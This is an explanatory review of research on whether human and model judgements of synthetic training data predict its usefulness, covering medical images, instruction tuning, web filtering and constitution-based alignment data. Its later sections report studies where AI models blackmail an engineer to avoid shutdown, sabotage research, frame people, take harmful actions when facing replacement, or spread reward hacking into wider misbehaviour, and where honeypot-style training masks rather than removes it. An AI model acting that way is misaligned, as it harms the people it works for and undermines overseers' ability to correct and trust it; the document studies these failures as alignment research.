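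The radiologists identified synthetic X-rays most often when the images showed fluid around the lungs (88%) or an enlarged heart (81%), compared with 75% for normal ones. These were also the two conditions that were easier to diagnose in synthetic images in the three-hospital study. Exaggerated signs of disease would explain both results, although the studies used different types of generators and small numbers of images.

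In GazeVal, the same radiologists could recognise most of the fake X-rays and still read the disease in them as reliably as in real ones. This is the study's most useful result for training data, because a classifier needs the disease to be there and may not be affected by an odd-looking rib. Wong and colleagues did not train a classifier to test this. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) did train models, using images from a general-purpose AI model. A clinician could tell these images from real ones 76% of the time. Models trained only on these images could recognise pneumonia, kidney stones and detached retinas in real ones, although the reliability of their predicted probabilities varied by task.

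The same study found that its synthetic Doppler ultrasound images, which show blood flow, could look plausible part by part even when the parts did not fit together as one patient's physiology. A quick look would miss this contradiction. Reviewers need medical knowledge to find it, and they need to be asked about the whole case, because they can judge an image "real" or "fake" without using that knowledge or checking whether the parts are consistent.

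### Comparisons of several generators

Only a few studies come close to a design that could show whether realism correlates with downstream performance. *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis* (2021) tested GANs from the simplest to the most elaborate on heart MRI, liver CT and photographs of the retina, and used the generated images to train a network to outline structures. The best generators fooled trained experts, but the outlining results suggested that none of them reproduced the full richness of the real data. Images that fooled experts were therefore not a substitute for real ones, although a realistic generator could still have been more useful than an unrealistic one.

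*Transesophageal Echocardiography Generation using Anatomical Models* (2024) offers the most direct support for human judgement. It compared generators of heart ultrasound images by FID, by how often people recognised the images as synthetic, and by how much the images helped a network to outline the heart's left ventricle. People's judgements predicted the improvement better than FID did. However, the researchers recognised each generator's images about as well as the medical experts did, so the judgements that predicted usefulness here did not require medical training. The images also did not have to be convincing to be useful, since adding synthetic images improved the outlines even though one expert classified 114 of 120 images correctly.

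*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports the opposite result for satellite images. People rated one dataset 3.42 out of 5 for realism and another 3.09, but networks trained to map land cover scored 58 out of 100 with the first and 66 with the second. One generator's images had the worst realism ratings and the worst FID when judged alone, but adding them to real images raised the score from 76.5 to 77.6. Each score is an average over six network designs, so one network's quirks are less likely to explain the reversal. But the datasets may have differed in more than realism, and results for land cover may not apply to medical images.

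The medical studies show that synthetic images sometimes improve a model even when an expert can tell they are synthetic, and sometimes add almost nothing even when they pass for real. Realism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain, but it may still be moderately correlated with one. The studies cannot show whether it is, because most provide only one data point each, on different tasks. Developers also tend to use how real the images look to decide when to stop training or which images to discard, so the published generators are all fairly realistic. Even a strong correlation would be hard to detect over so narrow a range.

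Woodland and colleagues have already done part of the missing experiment. They have expert ratings for sixteen generators and have published the trained generators, so another team could make images with each one, train the same model on them and measure the gains. With only four generators per organ, the team would have to compare generators within each organ and then combine the results. This approach could probably detect a strong link between realism and usefulness, but it would easily miss a modest one.

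## Whether readers can tell which text makes good training data

Text seems easier to judge than medical images, because any careful reader can spot a muddled explanation and one who knows the subject can spot a wrong answer. But developers also need to know whether text that readers rate highly trains better models. The evidence comes from instruction tuning, where many examples are synthetic, and from pretraining, where most text comes from web pages.

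### Learning from flawed examples

In 2022, developers relied heavily on people to write examples for instruction tuning, which was expensive and covered a narrow range of tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the language model GPT-3 write its own:

1. The researchers wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, usually six of theirs and two of its own, and had it write new ones.
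3. GPT-3 wrote an input for each new task where one was needed, such as a paragraph to summarise, and then an output. For classification tasks it chose the label first, because otherwise it produced mostly one kind of case. Asked for sentences to check for grammar, for instance, it usually wrote correct ones.
4. A program discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones and examples with obvious faults, such as an output that repeated its input. The remaining tasks joined the pool for the next round.
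5. With about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own writing.

One of the researchers then checked a random example for each of 200 instructions. The instruction made sense in 92% of cases and the input was suitable in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. 54% of the examples had no faults, so a strict reader would have rejected nearly half the dataset.

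Even so, GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-labelled examples and private user data, scored 40.8.

The scoring method helps to explain how such flawed data could do so much good. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and in a reference answer. If that series has L words, then

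ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the right answer to a question is "yes", a model that writes "yes" followed by 49 irrelevant words scores 2/51, or about 4 out of 100. A model that answers every yes-or-no question with a one-word guess averages 50. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should. An example with a wrong answer can still teach a model to give a short answer of the right kind and then stop.

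Scores on these tasks levelled off after a few hundred instructions. This also suggests that GPT-3 was mostly learning a format, since it could hardly have learned much else from so few examples.

The errors still did some harm. Wang and colleagues had a newer version of InstructGPT rewrite every output, kept the instructions and inputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. The new model did 10% better on 252 practical tasks graded by people. The reader who checked the data had found that outputs were the weakest part, and so had correctly identified what to repair. But the rewriting may have improved style as well as accuracy, so the gain doesn't measure the harm from wrong answers alone.

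### Readers' judgements of web pages

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared readers' judgements with downstream performance more directly, using web pages instead of synthetic text. They kept the model design and training recipe fixed and changed only the data. Their core score averages 22 tasks, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labelled 499 web pages as good or bad for training a language model. Their instructions described the skills the model would need. The examples of good pages included a noodle recipe, and the bad ones included a page of dial-in details for a prayer line. Three people judged each page, and the majority vote determined its label.

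The researchers then measured how well automatic filters agreed with these labels. A filter called AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a page would be helpful, had an AUC of about 82% for telling pages the readers liked from pages they disliked. A model trained on its selection had a core score of about 28.5. Models trained on the selections of several simple classifiers, based on words and short phrases, scored above 31. The best and worst classifiers of this type both had an AUC of only about 73%, so a developer could not have chosen between them by their agreement with readers.

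AskLLM still did better than no quality filter. In a comparison at the same scale, its selection scored 28.6, compared with 27.5 for web text without one and 30.2 for the best simple classifier.

One explanation is that the readers' labels were unreliable, since any two readers agreed on 71% of pages on average, where tossing coins would give 50%. But the relationship was no clearer on the 281 pages where all three readers agreed. The AUC may also be the wrong measure, because it depends on the order of all the pages, while the filters kept only about the top 15%. A filter could recognise bad pages as well as readers do and still rank different pages at the top. Li and colleagues suspect that people would choose too narrow a range of text.

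Their best classifier was trained on examples of good text from a synthetic instruction dataset and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. At a larger scale, a model trained on the text it selected had a core score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the classifier's examples came from Wikipedia. Many readers would probably have expected the Wikipedia examples to work better. In a smaller experiment, replacing a third of the best web text with Wikipedia articles, books, code and similar material lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9.

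### How a quality classifier chooses

A classifier of this kind doesn't simply find the pages most like its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal one gives page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are how likely the page is among the good examples and on the web as a whole. Suppose that textbook passages make up 4% of the good examples and 2% of the web, while worked answers make up 1% and 0.1%. Textbook passages score 0.67 and worked answers 0.91. A strict filter may therefore drop the textbook passages, even though they are four times as common among the good examples.

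Experiments with models of 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fit this account. Stricter filtering generally made the models better at answering school science questions. But with most sets of good examples, a very strict filter made the models worse at predicting those examples.

Training a model directly on good text also worked less well than using that text to train a filter. Nait Saada and colleagues selected the top 20% of web text with one classifier and treated it as an almost unlimited supply of good text. A model trained on this text answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly. They then used the same text as the good examples for a second classifier, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1% of web text answered 53.8% correctly. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and that small collections of excellent text are more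 useful for training a filter than for training a model.

They also propose a definition of quality that requires no reader or benchmark. Dataset A is cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text at least as well as a model trained on B does. Text with fewer scrambled pages mostly passed this test when compared with text that had more. Text with higher classifier scores did not pass consistently, so the classifier probably measures similarity to the benchmarks in style or subject more than general quality.

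### When unfiltered text wins

All these comparisons assume that a developer has more text than computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the opposite case. They applied five filters to a sample of raw web text containing 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, with as many passes through the text as helped, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections.

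The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw text than on most of the filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough training. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been too few for a fair test. When the researchers increased that to 100 million tokens, the raw text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

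Even deliberately spoiled text could help. Mohri and colleagues added twice as much text from other web pages, with the words of each page in random order. With enough training, this improved the predictions of a model with 330 million parameters. "Paris" still appears near "France" in such pages, although a reader would call them worthless.

Few developers can benefit from training on raw text yet. A model with one billion parameters did better on raw text than on text from a standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but it needed about ten passes with a sample of 10 billion tokens. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text on a full collection of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and the collection is 24,000 times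 the size of the largest sample they tested.

The two 2026 papers are therefore compatible. Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough filtered text to train without repeating any, so filtering had no downside. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the model could have learned from every page that the filter discarded.

### Checking answers and choosing teachers

Many recent instruction datasets consist of long worked solutions written by a "teacher" model, which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on such data. For each, they prepared 31,600 questions and answers, fine-tuned the same small model on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in maths, code and science.

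To find out whether checking answers helps, researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed and chose half of them in various ways. For maths questions, training on answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for answers chosen at random. On the maths benchmarks alone, the scores were 61.4 and 64.8. No check in any subject did clearly better than keeping all the answers. One possible reason is that teacher models make more mistakes on hard questions, so verification leaves too many easy ones. Another is that a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain many sound steps.

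Human checking had a similar result in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022). On multiple-choice questions about dates, a teacher can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the researchers hand-picked the solutions with correct reasoning. Students trained on these did 5–11% worse than students trained on every solution with the right final answer. The researchers point to a trade-off between quality and quantity, since the stricter check leaves fewer examples.

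A model that solves problems better is not always a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9, 8 and 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks, but QwQ-32B's students, the models trained on its output, did better on average. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal in training agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on the paper's benchmarks, but its students averaged 11.9, the lowest score of the five. Students of GLM 4.7, an older and weaker model, averaged 18.2. An expert who chose a teacher by the quality of its work might well have picked the wrong one.

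Language models were more useful for choosing questions. Guha and colleagues kept the coding questions a model rated hardest, and the maths and science questions to which a model gave the longest answers. For maths and code, this raised the average score by about 4 to 6 points compared with choosing questions at random. In the agent study, keeping the tasks with the longest answers from GPT-5 raised the average score from 14.1 to 17.4. But keeping those with the shortest answers also raised it, to 16.0, so difficulty may not fully explain the improvement.

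### Where careful selection has helped

The best-known results in favour of selection come from 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of carefully chosen examples, and people often liked its responses as much as those of far more heavily tuned models. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score the examples in Alpaca, a dataset made with a version of Self-Instruct. A model trained on only the high-scoring examples did better than one trained on all of them.

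Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, let a model select its own training data. It read web pages, wrote an instruction that each page could answer, and kept the pairs it rated highest. After two rounds, the resulting model outranked every other LLaMA-based model on a public leaderboard, excluding those trained on a stronger model's outputs. This result reflects both the selection and the rest of the method, including the use of human-written text as the answers.

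Developers also hand-picked small datasets for reasoning models, such as s1 and LIMO, which contain around 1,000 challenging questions each. Guha and colleagues report that their data outperformed both of these and several much larger datasets. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples, too many to check by hand. Developers on projects like this apply their judgement to the recipe rather than to individual examples, and they test each choice by training a small model. The choice of source matters most. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, and the models trained on them scored between zero and about 32% on a test of fixing software.

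LLM judges are now used to describe data as well as to discard it. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) used them in *FineVision* to score 89 million question-and-answer turns about images on four scales, including relevance and formatting. Keeping a broad range of examples produced better models than filtering aggressively by these scores, so they left the data in and published the scores. LLM judges can also grade text against a constitution or screen it for an unwanted trait, but those tasks need separate evidence.

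### Why the studies disagree

Scale explains part of the disagreement. A few hundred examples can teach a model the format of a good answer, and people can choose that many carefully. Teaching a model to solve competition maths takes far more examples, and discarding one is a loss unless another can replace it. In pretraining, the balance between quality and quantity also depends on model size and available computing power.

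How researchers test the model probably matters as much. *LIMA* and *AlpaGasus* relied largely on people or LLM judges to compare responses. If readers choose the training examples they like, and the model imitates them, other readers will tend to like the result. *DataComp-LM* and *OpenThoughts* mostly measured whether answers were correct, which depends much less on readers' taste.

Quality also means different things across the studies. Readers and judges looked for general usefulness, correct reasoning, good writing or difficulty, and a maths problem can be difficult without being well written. General ratings of usefulness were a poor guide to which text made good training data, but judgements of difficulty and of which part of an example was faulty led to improvements, so the results don't rule out that readers can recognise good training data. No study tested all these kinds of judgement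 on the same data, so the comparison between them is tentative.

### What an average score hides

The downstream evidence has a weakness of its own, because an average can rise while an important skill gets worse. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers for maths questions:

| Teacher | Average of all benchmarks | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 10.9 |
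| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 14.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 7.1 |

QwQ-32B has the highest average, but models trained on its output were worse at coding than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's. The developers could make up for this with separate coding data because they had tested coding. They could not have detected the weakness from the other scores.

*DataComp-LM* includes a case where the main measure, the core score, showed almost none of the damage. The model's core score was 44.5 when a program deleted repeated lines as short as five words from the training data, and 45.3 when it spared lines of fewer than 13 words. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing would give 25%, the scores were 32.5% and 44.3%. The researchers note that the stricter setting would remove short lines such as the ingredients in a recipe. The two runs also split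 up the data differently before deleting repeats, but at a smaller scale, with the same split, the core scores had been practically equal, at 40.6 and 40.5.

The core score can also undervalue good data. After instruction tuning, the project's largest model fell from 56.0 to 55.0 on the core tasks but rose from 2.1% to 52.5% on school maths problems. A developer who looked only at the core score would have rejected the data that produced the gain in maths.

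Benchmarks that developers leave out of their experiments can reveal some of these losses. Raoof and colleagues set aside five such benchmarks. Their final model averaged 44.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9 for its strongest rival. But on one of the five, a test of healthcare tasks, their model scored 47.8 and the rival scored 62.6, so a hospital might do better with the rival.

Factual errors are especially easy to miss, because a benchmark asks about only a tiny fraction of the facts in the training data. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model will learn the wrong capital of France if it reads often enough that the capital is Copenhagen, however large the model is. They analyse a simplified model that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If a share p of that text is right, and a filter keeps a share a of the right statements and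 b of the wrong ones, the probability of the right answer after filtering is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Filtering helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong statements than of the right ones. Suppose 90% of the statements are right. A filter that favors polished writing might keep 2% of the right statements and 4% of the wrong ones, if the wrong ones come from more polished pages. The share of kept statements that are right then falls to 82%. A fact-checker who keeps 80% of the right statements and 20% of the wrong ones raises it to 97%.

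In a small search of web text, Mohri and colleagues found far more pages that supported the right answers to exam questions than pages that contradicted them. In astronomy, for example, the averages were 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting pages. This may be one reason raw web text did so well in their experiments. Synthetic text can be much less accurate: 42% of the outputs the reader checked in *Self-Instruct* were wrong or unacceptable. The success of unfiltered web pages is therefore little reason to stop checking facts in synthetic data.

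## Alignment data written by models from a constitution

Alignment data is training data meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a crime. Language models can write this data and grade it against a constitution. The constitution is the standard for judging the data, as an expert's knowledge is for judging a medical image. The downstream test is harder to design than for X-rays because nobody can list every situation an AI agent might meet, and the behaviour that worries developers most is rare in ordinary use. Developers therefore mostly test for that behaviour in invented scenarios.

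### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it would comply with most requests.

1. **Response.** The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app.
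2. **Critique.** The researchers pick one of 16 written principles at random and ask the model what is wrong with its answer. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm, and now advises against hacking. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until each prompt has four revisions.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
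5. **AI preference labels.** The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads a principle and estimates the probability that each answer is the better one.
6. **Preference model.** The researchers train a model on these comparisons, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, to give any response a score.
7. **Reinforcement learning.** The assistant writes responses, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that score highly.

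Bai and colleagues found that many of the step 2 critiques in samples from their largest model were inaccurate or overstated. In one case, a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop, and the model revised its answer to suggest food banks. A later critique said that so much talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. The first revision still removed most of the harm in most cases, and for large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores. As with the flawed examples in *Self-Instruct*, an expert who graded the critiques would probably have expected a worse result. The critiques were not included in the training data, so their errors mattered only when they made a revision worse.

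Crowdworkers evaluated the models by holding conversations in which they repeatedly chose between responses from two models. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 model versions. They judged the models trained on AI preference labels to be more harmless than those trained on human labels, and similarly helpful.

That comparison somewhat favoured the AI labels. When two responses were equally harmless, the crowdworkers grading the models had instructions to prefer one that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. But the rival model was trained on human labels from an earlier project, whose instructions had probably rewarded dodging. Bai and colleagues say this mismatch probably lowered the rival's score.

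They also found that too much reinforcement learning made the assistant preachy. It scolded users, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. A preference model that scores such phrases highly will keep rewarding them, so the problem can't be detected from its scores, but anyone who reads a few dozen responses will notice it.

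### Approved answers that barely helped

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of Claude, its own family of models. The researchers used three "honeypot" tests, which give an AI agent a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

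The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, and an LLM judge approved about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved correctly. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%, even though their scenarios were nearly the same as those in the tests. Selecting transcripts by a preference model's score was even less effective.

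The team then generated the responses with an added instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be deeply opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The responses now tended to give ethical reasons for declining, and the best instruction brought the rate down to about 3%. Results were similar when the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

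Two of the published transcripts show what changed with the added instruction. Without it, an AI that inspects fishing boats lists how a rival system threatens its goals, then declines in a sentence or two to sabotage the rival. With it, an AI under similar pressure explains that altering performance data would be falsifying records, admits that the way it is being assessed is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. A judge who checks only whether the AI misbehaved will approve both responses.

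The most efficient dataset contained no honeypots. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic defences, which once cut off 47,000 customers by accident. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what caused that accident, and suggests automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. The data came from a pipeline with six steps:

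1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Invent a scenario in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite that message to improve its quality.
5. Generate an answer, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

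| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of taking the bait |
|---|---|
| No extra data | 22% |
| Honeypots, approved by a judge (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with ethical reasons (about 29 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice to users, without step 6 | 19% |

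Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on a honeypot dataset 28 times larger. Without the final rewrite, the advice was hardly better than no extra data, even though the model that wrote the answers had been told to follow the constitution.

The judge's approval of the visible behaviour therefore poorly predicted how well the data would work. Judgement against a richer standard made the advice effective. In step 6, the reviewer compared each answer with a detailed account of good conduct and repaired whatever fell short, whereas the honeypot judge had only accepted or rejected responses. A judge who scored the reasoning as well as the decision might have distinguished the good honeypot data from the weak data before any training.

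Realism, by contrast, made little measurable difference. Much of the guidance for step 4 was about making messages sound human, for instance by not having users introduce themselves by name. Skipping step 4 raised the rate by about one percentage point, within the margin of error.

The experiment leaves some doubt about why the rewrite worked, because a second pass can make an answer clearer and more thorough as well as closer to the constitution. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) could separate these effects, since it adapts the same method to build two datasets of about 18,000 documents each, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work. If models trained on the constitution dataset behave better than those trained on the handbook dataset, careful rewriting alone can't be the reason.

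The comparison between advice and honeypots also changed two things at once, because only the advice went through step 6. Honeypots might have needed far fewer tokens too if their answers had been rewritten in the same way.

### Training close to the test

The large honeypot dataset and the small advice dataset both brought the rate to about 1%, so a developer who had only the honeypot score would have rated them equally good. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score.

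Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike its training data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

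A model trained on thousands of honeypots may have learned how to act in a honeypot and little else, so its results on honeypot tests may not show how it behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Developers in medical imaging guard against something similar when they keep test patients out of the generator's training set. Here, no individual test case had leaked, but the model was too familiar with the whole type of scenario.

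Testing on a different type of scenario would have revealed the failure, ideally with scenarios that someone else had chosen before the developers wrote the training data. The advice data did not fully meet that standard either. Its format differed greatly from that of the honeypots, but its pipeline began with a summary of the fault the team wanted to fix, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

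Gaps in the training data seem to have been part of the original problem. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the honeypots involved an agent with access to email. In a later experiment, the team added tool descriptions to some of the old conversations. Although the tools were not useful for any of the requests, scores on the honeypots improved faster during training. The gain was small but significant. No single conversation in the old data was faulty, so a reviewer reading them one by one would have had no reason to object.

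### Teaching principles before behaviour

Developers can also teach a constitution through midtraining, in which a model is trained on documents about the principles after pretraining and before it learns to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Another instance of Claude rewrote each document, and a final step scored it for consistency with the constitution. In one set of experiments, training on a large dataset of this kind lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

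*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested how such documents change what a model learns from later examples. A model spec describes a model's intended behaviour, much like a constitution. The team wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed these tastes to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a fondness for American things. The team trained a separate copy of a small model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy expressed more pro-American political opinions.

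Both models were trained on the same conversations about cheese, so no expert could have predicted from the conversations alone what a model would learn from them. The expert would also need to know what the model had been trained on before.

The same method reduced harmful actions by email agents that discover they may be replaced. The rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without midtraining, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. Each figure is an average over four training runs. With enough fine-tuning data, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining.

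Explanations helped here too. Li and colleagues compared three specs: one that only listed five rules, one that also explained the values behind them, and one that added detailed sub-rules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. The figure was 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) introduced synthetic documents even earlier in training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with documents about AIs in high-stakes situations making up about 1% of the text. They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Adding documents in which the AI behaved well reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

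The researchers generated those documents from the test questions, averaging about 2,800 per question, so the documents were very close to the test. They kept 1,503 questions from another source out of this process. On these, the share fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But the held-out questions had the same two-option format and covered the same kinds of risk. After further training as an assistant, and when prompted to behave well, the model still chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model not trained on the documents.

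OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests how far the effect extends. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues, a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI misbehaved, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about maths, code and other problems, without any safety training.

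On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic chat tests, the model trained on good behaviour and the one trained on bad behaviour mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model without documents. In tests of agents, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

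Without the copy trained on bad behaviour as a control, the chat results would have looked like a success for stories about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by drawing the model's attention to alignment failures, which it can then learn to avoid. Tice and colleagues had also seen a hint of this. Their documents about misbehaving AIs raised the share of misaligned choices at first, but after assistant training that model did better than one trained without synthetic documents. A reviewer who screened documents by the behaviour they portray would have rejected text that turned out to be harmless or even useful.

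OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents and different later training, so their results don't contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that stage was designed to make the model less harmful.

Models that learn to reward hack, or cheat on training tasks, sometimes start to misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tasks, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

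### When 2% of the examples disagree

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional world to test when midtraining fails. In this world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, or it can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions price and always selects exactly one crew if any qualify.

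The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on unrelated documents.

Next, the team replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with cases in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised this to just 17%.

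The 2% had so much influence partly because the other 98% gave no information about which motive was right. Imagine an ideal learner that compares two explanations of the examples, profit and the charter. Each example multiplies the odds by a factor r, which measures how much better profit explains that example:

odds of profit after training = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

For the 8,028 ambiguous examples, r is 1, so the odds stay the same. If each of the other 164 favours profit by 5% (r = 1.05), their combined factor is 1.05¹⁶⁴, or about 3,000. Odds of 9 to 1 against profit become about 330 to 1 in favour. A neural network does not calculate like this, but the arithmetic shows why a small share of the data can provide most of the evidence.

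The change did not show up in conversation. The models fine-tuned with and without the 164 examples scored about the same on a quiz about the charter, recited its rules equally well, and were equally likely to say they would put rules before profit. Baines and colleagues also trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning it on examples. That model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

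This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that models which answered open-ended questions about the constitution well also blackmailed less. The results probably differ because Kutasov and colleagues varied the documents under the same fine-tuning, whereas Baines and colleagues varied the fine-tuning after the same documents. A quiz about the principles mostly measures what a model learned from the documents, so it can miss damage from a later stage.

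Checking the documents would not have helped either, because the fault was in the assignments. An LLM judge had passed every document on five criteria, including whether it correctly stated the rules and reasoned from them, and the judge may well have been right.

A random sample of 100 assignments would include at least one of the conflicting cases 87% of the time, but it would look like any other sensible choice of crew unless the reader worked out which one the charter required. A short program could have checked all 8,192 assignments because the charter always settles the answer, but few real constitutions are that precise. The most direct test, which the researchers used, is to give the model cases in which the intended motive and its most likely rival lead to different actions, and see which action it takes.

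Baines and colleagues also repeated the email-agent experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* with some fine-tuning examples that violated the spec. For Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with these raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. Midtraining lowered the rate whether or not the bad examples were included, but the bad examples raised it by roughly as much with midtraining as without. They had less effect on Qwen3-32B.

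The 90% and 13% figures come from a simple, invented task, and most conditions had only one training run. But the collapse appeared in smaller models too, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers hope that a model will apply the whole constitution after training on examples of only part of it. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that depended on five of a charter's seven clauses. They also trained some of the models on documents that described all seven. Both groups learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly.

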